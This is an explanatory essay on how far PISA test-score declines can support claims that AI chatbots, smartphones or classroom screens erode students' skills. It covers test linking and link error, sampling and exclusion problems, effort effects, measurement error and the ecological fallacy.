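# How much can country-level test scores tell us about the effects of AI on human skill?

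## What do the test scores show, and what is claimed from them?

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000. Average scores have fallen in many of those countries over the past decade or so. Smartphones, social media and, lately, AI chatbots spread during the same years. Some writers connect the two trends, arguing that people become less able when they hand mental work to machines or spend their days on screens. PISA averages are aggregate data, which means they describe a country's 15-year-olds as a group, not as individuals. How much they can show about AI and human skill depends on how the test works, when the scores fell and exactly what someone claims from them.

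### How PISA works

PISA is like an opinion poll, as the speaker at the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) said. Each country draws a sample of schools and then a sample of students within them. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, representing about 33 million. Under the OECD's rules, students must be between 15 years and 3 months and 16 years and 2 months old and in grade 7 or higher. They take the two-hour test on a computer without revising for it, and the results do not affect their school grades. Rounds have normally come every three years (the pandemic delayed the 2021 round to 2022) and will now come every four, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Every round tests science, mathematics and reading but covers one of them in more detail: science in 2025, mathematics in 2022 and reading in 2018, according to the OECD's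 *What is PISA?*.

Students who take PISA don't receive individual results, and the US statistics agency NCES tells participants that the test "is not designed to produce individual test scores". Students answer different selections from a large pool of questions, and a statistical model then places question difficulty and student proficiency on a single scale, as the OECD explained for the 2018 round. This design gives up precision about each student to gain precision about the country. Researchers analyse the anonymous student records, but ministers and newspapers mostly look at the national averages, which can be ranked in a league table.

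Scores vary widely around those averages. In a typical OECD country, the student at the 90th percentile in science scores 258 points higher than the student at the 10th. The changes in national averages that make headlines are around a tenth of that.

A score point has no natural meaning. When each subject was first the main focus of the test, the OECD set the average of students across its member countries at 500 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 100. The OECD equates about 20 points with one year of schooling. However, its chapter *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that the gain per year ranges from around 25 points in the United Kingdom to only around 10 in Serbia, and warns against using one figure for every country. A fall of 28 points would therefore amount to little more than a year of learning in the United Kingdom and almost three years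 in Serbia. In its press release, the OECD still converts the ten-year fall in reading to about one and a half years of schooling.

### When the scores fell

*PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), a brochure for general readers, gives the ten-year changes in the table below. The three-year changes and the longer-term trends in each subject come from the OECD chapter.

| Subject | OECD average, 2015 to 2025 | OECD average, 2022 to 2025 | Longer course |
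|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 points | −14 points | Peak around 2012, then decline |
| Mathematics | −22 points | −9 points | Close to its 2003 level until 2018, then a sharp drop |
| Science | −7 points | No significant change | Peak in 2009, then gradual decline |

The 2025 averages were the lowest so far in all three subjects, but the fall was far from universal. Outside the OECD, reading fell by 16 points over the decade and mathematics by 8. Türkiye gained more than 30 points in each subject over the same period. Between 2022 and 2025, eight countries and economies improved in all three subjects. Latvia's reading score fell by 45 points in those three years.

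Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and smartphones became common in rich countries during the first half of the 2010s. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when that year's PISA round was over or nearly over. PISA 2025 is therefore the only round so far since chatbots became widely available. Mathematics scores fell by 22 points over the decade, and 13 of those points had been lost by 2022. Reading scores fell by 28 points over the same decade, half of them by 2022, but they had been declining since about 2012, so most of the fall from their peak also came before ChatGPT.

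Chatbots did not start the decline, but they could have added to the last 14 points of it in reading. One round of results is not enough to tell, particularly because these students also lived through a pandemic at the age of 10 or 11. PISA scores reflect "the cumulative learning experiences of students up to age 15", according to the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025*, and these students were about 13, with most of their schooling behind them, when ChatGPT appeared.

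The spread of smartphones fits the dates better, but only for reading. Science scores began to slip after 2009, when few teenagers owned a smartphone. Mathematics scores stayed level while the phones spread, then fell after 2018. The damage from phones may take time to build up, perhaps longer in one subject than in another. But an explanation that allows a different delay for each subject could fit almost any set of dates, so the match in timing would be weak evidence for it.

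### Four kinds of claim

People who cite these trends make claims that need very different amounts of evidence, often within one paragraph. The claim that needs the least is descriptive, that average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025. To support it, the samples must represent each country's students equally well in both years, and the tests must be equally difficult. Errors in the scores could undermine this claim, but it doesn't require knowing why scores fell.

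An association is a claim that scores move together with a second quantity. For instance, scores fell while screen time rose, or students who use computers more in class score lower. Such a claim needs a sound measure of both quantities and enough separate cases to make coincidence unlikely. The OECD chapter contains many such claims. For example, across countries, the change since 2022 in the share of students who call themselves curious about many different things correlates with the change in reading scores at r = 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two trends that each move in one direction for ten years are much weaker evidence, because almost anything that rose steadily after 2012 will correlate with falling scores.

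A claim that the technology lowered scores means that scores would have been higher if students had been less exposed to it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the claim needs a believable comparison, such as similar students who for some unrelated reason did not get the phones or laptops. It also has to account for confounders, which are third factors that influence both the exposure and the outcome. For example, a struggling school system might buy laptops because its results are poor, and laptops would then be associated with low scores without having caused them.

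A mechanistic claim also names the process that produces the effect, such as "skill fades because people stop using it." Supporting that claim requires evidence of the steps in between, namely that people practised less and that their practice declined before their ability did. A causal claim can be true even if the proposed mechanism is false. If phones lowered reading scores only by reducing teenagers' sleep, banning phones at night would help, but the theory that the skill faded from disuse would still be wrong.

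The word "erosion", common in this debate, covers two different mechanisms. One is skill loss, also called deskilling, in which a person can no longer do something without the tool that they once could. For example, a doctor might read scans less well after years of computer assistance. The other is failure to learn, in which a person never develops the skill because they used the tool instead of practicing. For example, a pupil who has a chatbot write every essay might never learn to write one. Both lead to poor unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task without the tool, but they call for different evidence and remedies.

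PISA cannot detect skill loss, because it tests each student only once. The students of 2025 are different people from the students of 2015, and a lower average means that the later group had learned less by age 15, or tried less hard on the day. Detecting a loss requires a second test of the same people, or at least of the same generation. The OECD chapter makes a rough comparison of this kind, between the students of PISA 2009 and adults born in 1992 to 1994 who later took the organisation's literacy test for adults. In many countries, among them Japan, England and the Nordic countries, literacy was higher around age 30 than at 15. In Korea, Hungary and New Zealand, among others, it rose in early adulthood but by about 30 had fallen back to near or below its level at 15. This second pattern is consistent with skill loss, although the two tests differ in design and the samples consist of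 different people.

### Who argues from the trends

When the 2025 results came out, Sawchuk (2026) expected them to fuel "red-hot concerns" about screen time and generative AI, but added that the test results can't establish cause and effect (*Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*). The people who have argued most prominently from falling scores differ in how careful they are about claiming causation.

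The OECD bases its case for a digital explanation more on details of the reading test than on the overall fall in scores. Success rates dropped fastest on tasks with long texts, and performance declined more in the later sections of the test than in the early ones. The share of "hasty readers", who answer quickly and wrongly, almost doubled between 2018 and 2025. These results are what one would expect if students had become less able, or less willing, to concentrate on a text. Over a similar period, students also reported reading less for pleasure and spending more time on social networks. The pandemic, the obvious alternative explanation, fits poorly. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020 and lost about 21 points in reading between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant change. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for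 education and skills, told reporters that the pandemic is "not a compelling explanation" because the decline began much earlier, according to K-12 Dive. Chatbots are not a compelling explanation either, because the decline also began before they were widely used.

Schleicher and Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, describe associations and do not claim to have established causes. In the foreword to the OECD's report, Schleicher writes "We cannot say for sure" before suggesting that the shift to skimming feeds "may be compromising" students' ability to handle complex texts. In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, he says of why performance is falling, "The data do not give us the answer". Cormann writes in the preface to the OECD's full report only that longer screen time and more digitalisation "have coincided with" weaker literacy.

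The foreword makes stronger claims about AI. Schleicher notes that students who use chatbots for tasks such as summarising texts score lower in science, but this compares individual students and is not part of the national trend. He then says without hedging that learning happens through "productive cognitive struggle" and that technology that bypasses this struggle "will undercut students' development". This claim about failure to learn may well be right, but it would need support from research on how people learn, since no PISA score measures struggle.

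Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and educator, makes a stronger claim about an older technology. In *Written Testimony* for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on technology and young people on 15 January 2026, he argues that schools' rapid adoption of laptops and learning software helps to explain why children's cognitive development has stalled or reversed. The strength of his case is that it has several independent parts. In PISA, students who report more computer use in class score lower, and he finds similar patterns in two international tests of younger children. He also proposes a mechanism, which is that digital devices train students to switch tasks constantly, and switching wastes time, causes errors and weakens memory.

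Horvath writes that screen exposure is "generally associated" with weaker outcomes, grants that tightly constrained practice software can help with basic skills, and says "This is not a debate about rejecting technology." But he still draws the causal conclusion that "indiscriminate digital expansion has weakened learning environments". His PISA evidence supports a weaker claim than that. He says scores fall steadily as screen time rises, and attributes any apparent benefit of light use to the test's move from paper to computer, which penalised students who were unused to devices. In the 2025 data, however, a decade after that move, the OECD still finds that moderate use of devices for learning goes with higher science scores.

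The other weak part is a table of results from 398 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier studies. The table lists the average effect of educational technology as −0.13 standard deviations. Horvath got this figure by taking a published average of +0.29, which means that students who used the technology did better than the comparison groups, and subtracting 0.42, his estimate of what ordinary teaching achieves. He argues that schools should not spend money and lesson time on tools that do less than ordinary teaching. A school board might reasonably agree, but his argument does not explain why national scores fell.

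Horvath has since extended the argument to AI. In *America's math and reading scores tanked after schools ditched textbooks for screens* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says that novices who use tools built to save experts effort fail to learn a skill rather than lose one: "you don't learn the skill. You simply learn dependency." The same article reports that he cites PISA for the claim that Generation Z is the first in modern history to be less cognitively capable than its parents. PISA cannot support this claim, because the first students to take it were born around 1984 and most parents of Generation Z were born earlier.

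The broadest of these arguments comes from John Burn-Murdoch, chief data reporter of the Financial Times, who asked in March 2025 whether humans had passed "peak brain power". He set teenagers' test scores beside falling literacy and numeracy among adults, a decline in leisure reading, and a growing share of 18-year-olds who report trouble thinking, concentrating or learning new things. Daily Nous' *Are Human Reasoning Abilities Declining?* (2025) lists the evidence and quotes his explanation, "a shift in our relationship with information", meaning a move from pages people chose to read to endless feeds and notifications. The decline among adults is the strongest part of his case, because worse classrooms or a bad curriculum might explain the 15-year-olds' scores but could hardly explain lower scores among people who left school decades ago.

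Burn-Murdoch also states limits. He does not think the brain's biology has changed, and there has been "remarkably little" long-running research on the question, a phrase quoted in The Week's *Have we reached 'peak cognition'?*. His evidence for the cause is that the turning point in the early 2010s coincides with the change in online habits, which he calls "noteworthy". This is an association in time, and the mathematics scores do not fit it well because they held level until 2018. The piece was also not mainly about AI. The newest PISA scores he could have used came from 2022, before chatbots could have affected them. Semafor's *Experts question if our mental capacity is eroding* (2025) nevertheless opened its summary of the piece with people who say that AI tools are eroding their critical thinking, then went directly to the falling scores.

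## Do the figures measure what the argument needs?

Anyone who cites falling scores as evidence that technology is eroding skill needs a measure of students' skill that is comparable from year to year, and a measure of how much they rely on technology. PISA measures large changes in performance fairly well but barely measures reliance on technology.

### How different years share one scale

The model that places students who answered different questions on a single scale is based on item response theory, as the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* explains. It has to allow for the difficulty of the questions, partly because the test is adaptive, which means that the computer picks harder or easier blocks of questions according to a student's earlier answers. In a common form of the model, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

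P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's proficiency, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. When θ equals b, the student has an even chance. A student who gets half of a hard set right therefore scores higher than one who gets half of an easy set right.

To compare PISA results from 2025 with those from 2022, the OECD repeats questions from earlier rounds. If students do worse on nearly all of them, the OECD's model produces a lower estimate of proficiency. However, a question about a paper train timetable may become harder because few teenagers have ever used such a timetable, even if they read as well as before. The comparison requires enough repeated questions, and their properties must stay the same over time, according to the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles*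 (2019).

A different choice of repeated questions would give a slightly different trend, and link error is the estimate of this uncertainty. Robitzsch and Lüdtke note that PISA has estimated it by a new method since 2015. Testing more students does not reduce link error. Averaging over more countries does not reduce it either, because the OECD applies the same link error to every country. For the same reason, link error largely cancels out when someone compares one country's change with another's, so it matters most for claims that scores are falling everywhere.

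### When a change is larger than its error

The standard error of a change combines the sampling uncertainty of the two years with the link error:

SE(change) = √(SE₂₀₂₂² + SE₂₀₂₅² + link error²)

By the usual convention, a change is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times this figure.

Spain's science score fell by 7 points between 2022 and 2025, yet the country note in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026) describes the score as the "same as in 2022". Suppose, for illustration, that each year's average has a standard error of 2 points and that the link error is 2.5 points. Without the link error, the standard error of the change would be √(4 + 4) = 2.8, and a 7-point fall would be significant. Including the link error raises the standard error to √(4 + 4 + 6.25) = 3.8. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a fall of about 14 points to a gain of less than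 half a point, so the change is not statistically significant. "Same" is still too strong, because the result is also compatible with a 14-point fall. Spain's 23-point fall in reading would be significant under any reasonable assumptions.

The published averages give an idea of how large link error is. *PISA 2025: national report for England* (Ingram, Hillier, Stiff and colleagues, 2026) gives an average science score for 35 OECD countries of 489 in 2018 and 484 in 2025, and reports that the difference is not significant. With that many countries, sampling error should be well under a point, so nearly all of the uncertainty must come from the link. If a gap of about 5 points is not significant, the link error between those two rounds must be at least about 2 points.

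An error of that size does not cast doubt on the 14-point fall in average reading scores since 2022, but it does matter for small national changes. Even England's 9-point rise in science between 2018 and 2025 was not statistically significant.

### Changes to the test

Most countries moved the test from paper to computer in 2015. Students may do worse on a screen because they are not used to it, and the adjustment for this is imperfect. The switch cannot explain the 28-point fall in reading since 2015, because OECD countries took the test on computers at both the start and end of that decade. But reading peaked around 2012, in the last round on paper, so the first drop after the peak may reflect the switch as well as any real decline. This makes it harder to tell when the decline began, and arguments that blame smartphones depend heavily on that date.

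The test has since changed in other ways. PISA introduced adaptive testing for reading in 2018, mathematics in 2022 and science in 2025, according to the Danish methods report *PISA 2025: Data og metode* (Dietrich and Klingsbjerg-Besrechel, 2026). Mathematics also had a new framework, the document that defines what the test covers, in 2022. The OECD cautions that changes in a country's mathematics scores between 2018 and 2022 partly reflect how its students did on the newly emphasised material relative to students in other countries. The sharp drop in mathematics therefore began in the same round as the new framework and adaptive testing.

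Reading scores are more comparable between 2022 and 2025, because the framework did not change and the 2025 questions all came from earlier rounds. Reading also had the largest fall. Science had a new framework, many new questions and a new adaptive design, yet its average score hardly changed. If redesign were driving the results, one would expect science scores to have changed more than reading scores.

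### Changes in who takes it

An average can also change because different students sit the test. Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) reported that schools in Catalonia exempted 23.2% of students in 2025 and that the region's scores rose in all three subjects, to above the Spanish and OECD averages, but these results are invalid.

*'Parents see themselves more as a client of the school'* (Lurye, 2026) reports that too few schools and students took part in the United States. The OECD published the American results with a warning that it could neither rule out bias nor determine its likely direction. Chalkbeat (2026) noted that only Albania's results carried a similarly serious warning. Reported American scores have fallen since 2022 by 14 points in reading and 2 in mathematics, and risen by 2 in science, but the true changes could be better or worse. The OECD may adjust the results as new evidence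 on data quality emerges.

Milder problems are common. PISA's standards allow countries to exclude up to 5% of students, for reasons such as severe disability or too little experience of the test language. About a quarter of participating countries exceeded that limit in 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. Scotland excluded 7.9%. The Scottish students who took the test also had slightly higher earlier attainment than the full sample, but much the same was true in 2022. A bias that stays constant distorts a country's scores but not the change in them from one round of tests to the next.

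Denmark is a harder case, because its sample changed between rounds. The share of originally sampled schools that took part fell from 90% in 2022 to 46% in 2025. Replacement schools raised the 2025 figure to 76%, still below the required 85%. Dietrich and Klingsbjerg-Besrechel report that participating and non-participating schools did not differ significantly on the characteristics examined. This is reassuring, but the schools could still differ in ways that aren't recorded in any register.

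Denmark also cut its exclusions from 11.6% to 8.3%, partly by persuading more dyslexic students to take a shorter version of the test. Even if the extra 3.3% of students scored 100 points below everyone else, they would lower the national average by only about 3 points, so the change in exclusions explains little of the 29-point fall in Denmark's reading score.

Latvia had the largest reading decline of any country with comparable results, at 45 points. In 2022, about 28% of its students took PISA in Russian, but in 2025 everyone took it in Latvian, according to the OECD's country note. Meanwhile, Latvia made Latvian the only language of instruction in compulsory schooling and introduced new curriculum standards. If taking the test in Latvian instead of Russian lowered scores by 60 points for 28% of students, it would account for 17 of the 45 points. The actual effect is unknown, but these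 changes make Latvia's decline a poor example of what technology does to reading.

None of this explains the general decline. The OECD found that changes in the student population do not account for it, and concluded that the fall in reading is unlikely to be a measurement artefact. This seems right, given the size of the fall and its spread across countries with very different sampling problems.

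### Effort and hasty reading

PISA has no consequences for the students who take it, so their scores reflect effort as well as ability. In most countries, students reported making less effort in 2025 than students did in 2022 or 2018. Average scores could therefore have fallen somewhat without any change in what students can do when they try.

The OECD tested whether scores have fallen because teenagers tire more during the test than they used to. Students are randomly assigned to take reading in the first or second hour, so the two groups are equivalent. Those who take it in the second hour often score lower, by more than 10 points on average across 35 OECD countries. But that gap has not widened over time, and in most countries the fall since 2018 was, if anything, larger among students who took reading first. In science, the OECD rotated the order of the questions for a quarter of the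 students. Results were slightly worse towards the end of the test in most countries, but countries with larger drops during the test had not declined more since earlier rounds.

Careless answers to the questionnaire also did not become more common. One set of statements includes both "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school", so a student who gives the same answer to every statement in the set is probably not reading them. The share of students who did this was somewhat lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

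These results are evidence against fatigue, but weaker evidence against low effort, because a student who rushes from the first minute does equally badly in both hours. The questionnaire is also a weak test, because a sentence about friendship takes far less effort than a page of argument.

The clearest sign of rushing comes from the start of the reading test, where students quickly judge simple statements. The OECD reports that the share of hasty readers there rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Hasty answers also became more common in the rest of the reading test, and students reached more of the questions by the end.

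Hasty readers alone cannot explain the decline. If an extra 5% of students became hasty and each lost 100 points as a result, a full standard deviation on the original scale, the average would fall by 5 points. Reading scores fell by 14 points in the last three years alone. Students who rush only some questions would add to the effect, but much of the fall must come from students who were not classed as hasty.

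Hasty reading could be a flaw in the measurement or the loss people are worried about, depending on what they think has been lost. If they think endless feeds have weakened the habit of sustained attention, they should expect students to rush, and correcting for it would remove the effect. But if the worry is that students can no longer understand a difficult text, rushing makes it hard to tell, because students may score badly on texts they could understand. Skill loss and failure to learn both concern ability, so hasty reading is evidence for neither until someone shows that these students would still do badly if they tried. Researchers could test this by offering a randomly chosen half of the students a reward for correct answers. If the reward closed most of the gap with earlier years, the main problem would be motivation.

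### Other tests

A different test has its own questions, samples and error in linking one round's scores to the next, so agreement between tests is stronger evidence than another round of PISA. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, and PIRLS, a test of reading in primary school, are designed for comparison over time. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* reports that each test keeps 60% of its questions for the next round. The 2007 and 2011 TIMSS tests of eighth-grade mathematics had 126 questions in common.

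Results from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, partly match those from PISA. The declines in adult literacy and numeracy that Burn-Murdoch cites point in the same direction, and they do not depend on how hard 15-year-olds try. But the two surveys show different trends for young people in Sweden. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business association, used PIAAC to compare upper-secondary students aged 16 to 19 in 2012 and 2023. It found that they had improved markedly in both subjects, with a gain about twice as large in numeracy as in reading. Sweden's PISA scores fell between 2015 and 2025 at a rate of 36 points per decade in reading and 33 in mathematics.

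The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Swedish PIAAC comparison starts three years earlier and ends in 2023, whereas much of the PISA decline, 21 points in reading and 18 in mathematics, came between 2022 and 2025. The surveys also cover different ages. Still, a writer could cite one survey to argue that young Swedes are losing skills and the other to argue that they are gaining them, so a claim about national decline should not depend on one test and one pair of dates.

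### What stands in for reliance on technology

Claims about AI and skill are usually about delegation, meaning how much of a task a person hands to a machine. No country-level series measures this. Researchers instead use internet access, hours on devices or chatbot use, none of which is the same as delegation.

Internet penetration, the share of a population that is online, is the least direct measure of delegation. A person counts as online whether they use the internet to check the weather or to have an essay written.

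Device hours are a closer measure, but they combine very different activities. Students in OECD countries reported spending an average of 1.7 hours a day at school on digital devices for learning and 1.1 hours for leisure. An hour of "learning" might be spent drafting an essay or copying one. The figures also depend on students estimating their own time, which few people do well.

PISA's questions about chatbots are the most relevant. Across OECD countries, 46% of students said they used chatbots to help them learn at least once a week. About 30% often used them to summarise a text they had to read, and 29% to prepare text for writing assignments. Only 14% said they never or almost never used them for any of the learning tasks in the survey. But "at least once a week" covers both a student who asks one question a week and a student who has a chatbot do every assignment. Two students who ask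 for the same summary may also use it very differently, one to check their understanding after reading the original and the other instead of reading the original.

Timing is also a problem, because a PISA score reflects about ten years of schooling, while the chatbot questions cover recent habits. A student who started using chatbots heavily last month can give the same answers as one who has used them heavily for two years.

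### How errors in the exposure distort a slope

Suppose that a student's score depends on true exposure x, with a slope of β points per hour. The researcher sees only reported exposure, w = x + u, where u is random error unrelated to true exposure or to anything else that affects scores. In a large sample, the estimated slope approaches

β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is always below 1 when there is any error, so the estimate shrinks towards zero. If true use has a standard deviation of 2 hours and the reporting error does too, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 4), or one half. A real loss of 10 points per hour would look like a loss of 5. Statisticians call this attenuation, and it means that a weak association in survey data may hide a stronger one.

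The true effect is certain to be larger than the estimate only if the error is random. Averaging over thousands of students removes most random error from a country's figure, but it does not remove errors that the country's students share. The OECD warns in its country note on Latvia that differences between countries in questionnaire answers may reflect response habits, cultural norms or different readings of the question.

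Shared errors can bias a slope in either direction. Suppose students everywhere really use devices for 2 hours a day and that use has no effect on scores. Half of the countries average 520 points and the other half 460. If students in the high-scoring countries report 1.5 hours and those in the low-scoring countries report 2.5, scores will appear to fall by 60 points per hour of use. If the reporting habits are reversed, scores will appear to rise by the same amount. Shared errors can also exaggerate a real effect. If students in every country report half of their true hours, the reported differences between countries will be half the true differences, and the slope per reported hour will be twice the true one.

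Errors in the scores matter less if they are the same everywhere. A link error that lowers every country's 2025 score by 3 points does not change the slope of scores against exposure across countries. Errors specific to one country are more dangerous because they may correlate with exposure. Latvian students reported more device use for learning at school than the OECD average (2.2 hours a day against 1.7) and more weekly chatbot use (51% against 46%). Latvia also had the largest fall in reading, in the years when it changed the test language for more than a quarter of its students. An analysis that compared falling scores with device or chatbot use would count Latvia's whole fall as evidence against the technology, including whatever part came from the change of language.

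## Why can countries show one pattern and individuals another?

Even if PISA measured every country's scores and AI use without error, and scores were lower in countries with more AI use, students who use AI would not necessarily score lower than students who don't. The relationship between country averages (the between-country association) can differ in size, and even in direction, from the relationship among students in the same country (the within-country association). Inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

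### Robinson's census figures

W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to show how much a correlation among individuals can differ from one among groups. About 9.9% of foreign-born people aged 10 and over were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the country, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was positive, though weak. But states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, so the correlation among states was negative.

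| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine census regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

The sign changed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Anyone who had only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. (Te Grotenhuis and colleagues found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data. The corrected figure for foreign birth is −0.46, which leaves his point intact.)

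For race, the correlation has the same sign at every level but differs in strength. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate. The gap is large, but most people in both groups could read, so race was a poor guide to whether a particular person could. Averaging over a state removes the differences between its residents, and averaging over a region removes still more. The correlation of 0.946 across nine regions therefore describes the regions very well but hardly applies to individuals.

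Many of the best-known sociological studies of the time relied on correlations of this kind, usually because researchers had no data on individuals. Robinson asked whether group correlations could substitute for individual ones and answered, "They cannot." The psychologist E. L. Thorndike had already described the problem in a 1939 article, and Selvin named it the "ecological fallacy" in 1958, according to a passage by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer quoted in Gelman (2011), *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*.

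### How a correlation splits in two

Robinson also gave the exact relationship between the correlations. In modern notation, it is

r = η_X η_Y r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_within

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_between is the correlation between group averages, and r_within is the average correlation inside the groups. The terms η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of the variance in X and Y that lie between groups. If every country had the same average score, η_Y would be 0 and only the within-country part would remain.

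Suppose that 10% of the variance in test scores lies between countries, and 10% of the variance in AI use does too. The formula becomes r = 0.1 × r_between + 0.9 × r_within. With a between-country correlation of 0.6 and a within-country correlation of −0.1, the overall correlation is 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03. One researcher could correctly report a strong positive association between AI use and scores across countries, another a weak negative one among students within countries, and a third almost none among all the world's students pooled together.

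National averages give only r_between in this formula. Without further information, the same averages are compatible with any within-country correlation from −1 to 1.

Robinson's formula also explains why the correlations in his table grow as the areas get larger. When states are merged into regions, less of the variance lies between areas, so the same covariance between averages gives a higher correlation. He noted that the within-area correlation also changes, which has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Countries are very large groups, so strong correlations between their averages should not be surprising, and the strength of those correlations does not measure how much a technology affects a student.

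### An invented example with AI users

Consider three countries of equal size. In each of them, students who use AI score 20 points lower than students who don't.

| Country | Share using AI | Non-users' average | Users' average | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 440 | 420 | 434 |
| B | 50% | 480 | 460 | 470 |
| C | 70% | 520 | 500 | 506 |

The national average scores rise by 36 points for every additional 20 percentage points of AI use, and the correlation between the two is exactly 1. This pattern arises because people do better in country C than in country A whether or not they use AI. Country C may be richer and have better schools, as well as more computers for running chatbots. These differences make AI look hugely beneficial on a chart of countries.

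Data on individuals does not solve the problem if the researcher ignores which country each student lives in. Across all the students in this example, users average 471 points and non-users 469. The 20-point gap disappears because almost half of the users live in the country with the highest scores and only a fifth live in the country with the lowest.

The error can just as easily make a technology look harmful. If non-users instead averaged 520 in country A, 480 in B and 440 in C, and users scored 20 points higher than non-users in each country, the national averages would be 526, 490 and 454. A newspaper could correctly report that scores are lowest where AI use is highest, even though AI users do better in every country.

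The same arithmetic applies when the groups are years instead of countries. "Scores fell while screen time rose" compares the average student of 2015 with the average student of 2025. It doesn't show whether the students with the most screen time account for the fall. The two national trends would look the same if scores had dropped equally among heavy and light users, or even mainly among students who hardly use a screen.

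### The gap in PISA 2025

PISA contains a real example involving school computers. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 results, reports both associations within education systems and correlations between them. The figures below are for science scores. The within-system figures are averages across OECD countries, before and after the OECD accounted for students' and schools' socio-economic background.

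| Measure | Within systems, before | Within systems, after | Correlation between OECD countries | Correlation between all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers per student | 0 points | 0 points | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Lack of digital resources | −13 points | −2 points | −0.44 | −0.66 |
| Poor-quality digital resources | −14 points | −1 point | −0.39 | −0.65 |

Within the average OECD country, students in schools with more computers score no higher than students in schools with fewer. Countries with more computers per student, however, score clearly higher than countries with fewer. The two associations are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they still differ, because the within-country association would be zero in any unit.

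National wealth may explain part of the correlation between computers and scores across countries. When the OECD accounts for GDP per capita, the correlation among all participants falls from 0.60 to 0.37. Among OECD countries, however, it barely changes, from 0.44 to 0.46, so income alone doesn't explain the link there. Within countries, the association averages zero but varies from one country to another. Before the adjustment for social background, it was significantly negative in 23 systems and significantly positive in 18.

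PISA statistics can be used to support nearly opposite conclusions about the effect of computers on students. Someone who took the correlation between countries for that effect would tell governments to buy more computers. Horvath draws the other conclusion in his Senate testimony, which relies on the scores of students who report more or less computer use in class.

The link between students' attitudes to a school subject and their scores reverses when countries are compared instead of individuals, a pattern researchers call the attitude-achievement paradox. In both PISA and TIMSS, students who are confident in mathematics or enjoy it tend to score higher than others in their own country, but countries whose students report more confidence and enjoyment tend to score lower. Students in Japan and Korea, for example, score high but report modest confidence. One likely reason is that students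 judge themselves against their classmates and by local standards, so a student who would feel average in Tokyo might feel gifted in a country with lower scores.

The OECD plots each education system's average use of AI for schoolwork against its average science score. Its index of use combines how often students use chatbots to summarise a text, research a new topic, draft written work and help them learn in general. Systems that score above the OECD average differ widely in how much their students use AI, so the plot does not show a simple rule that more AI goes with lower scores. Students in Japan and Estonia use it relatively little, and the OECD contrasts these two with Korea and Singapore, which have large national programmes for digital learning. Chinese Taipei does not fit an explanation based on such programmes, because it has had one since 2021 and its students still use AI relatively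 little.

AI use varies less among the lower-scoring education systems. The OECD hypothesizes that these systems took up AI faster to compensate for weak results. If so, low scores led to AI use rather than the reverse. But a single round of data cannot show which came first, and a system's average cannot show whether its weaker students are the ones using chatbots.

A correlation coefficient for the plot would not settle that either. Japan's students could score high because they learn more without chatbots, or the country's low AI use and high scores could have unrelated causes.

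### What averages do pin down

National averages do limit what can be true of individuals. Suppose that 30% of a country's students are low performers and that 46%, the OECD average, use a chatbot every week to help them learn. If no weekly users are low performers, then 30 out of every 54 other students, or 56%, are low performers. If every low performer is a weekly user, then 30 out of every 46 weekly users, or 65%, are low performers. The share of low performers can therefore be anything from 0 to 65% among weekly users and from 0 to 56% among other students.

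Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this method of bounds in 1953. If L is the share of low performers and U is the share of users, the share of low performers among users is at least the larger of 0 and (L + U − 1)/U, and at most the smaller of 1 and L/U. These bounds follow from counting, so they need no assumptions about behaviour.

A country's average puts tighter limits on a group's possible results when almost everyone belongs to that group. About 86% of students in OECD countries have used a chatbot for at least one of the learning tasks in the survey. If 30% of all students are low performers, the share among these users must be between 19% and 35%, which is a useful range. But among the remaining 14% of students, the share could be anywhere from none to all. The difference between users and non-users could therefore be anything from 81 percentage points in the users' favour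 to 35 points against them. As chatbots spread to nearly all students, we will be able to infer more about users from averages, but less about how they compare with non-users.

PISA records each student's answers about AI together with their test performance, so we can find out how its chatbot users score without using bounds. The bounds matter when the only measure of technology is national, such as internet penetration, or when the test and the technology survey covered different people.

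To get a single estimate instead of a range, a researcher has to add an assumption. The statistician Leo Goodman proposed a way to do so in 1953. For each country,

L = pU + q(1 − U)

where p is the share of low performers among users and q is the share among non-users. This must be true, because every student belongs to one group or the other. However, it contains two unknowns for each country and only one equation. Goodman's regression assumes that p and q are the same everywhere, or at least that they do not vary systematically with the share of users. The researcher can then fit a straight line through the countries and read off its value where everyone is a user and where nobody is.

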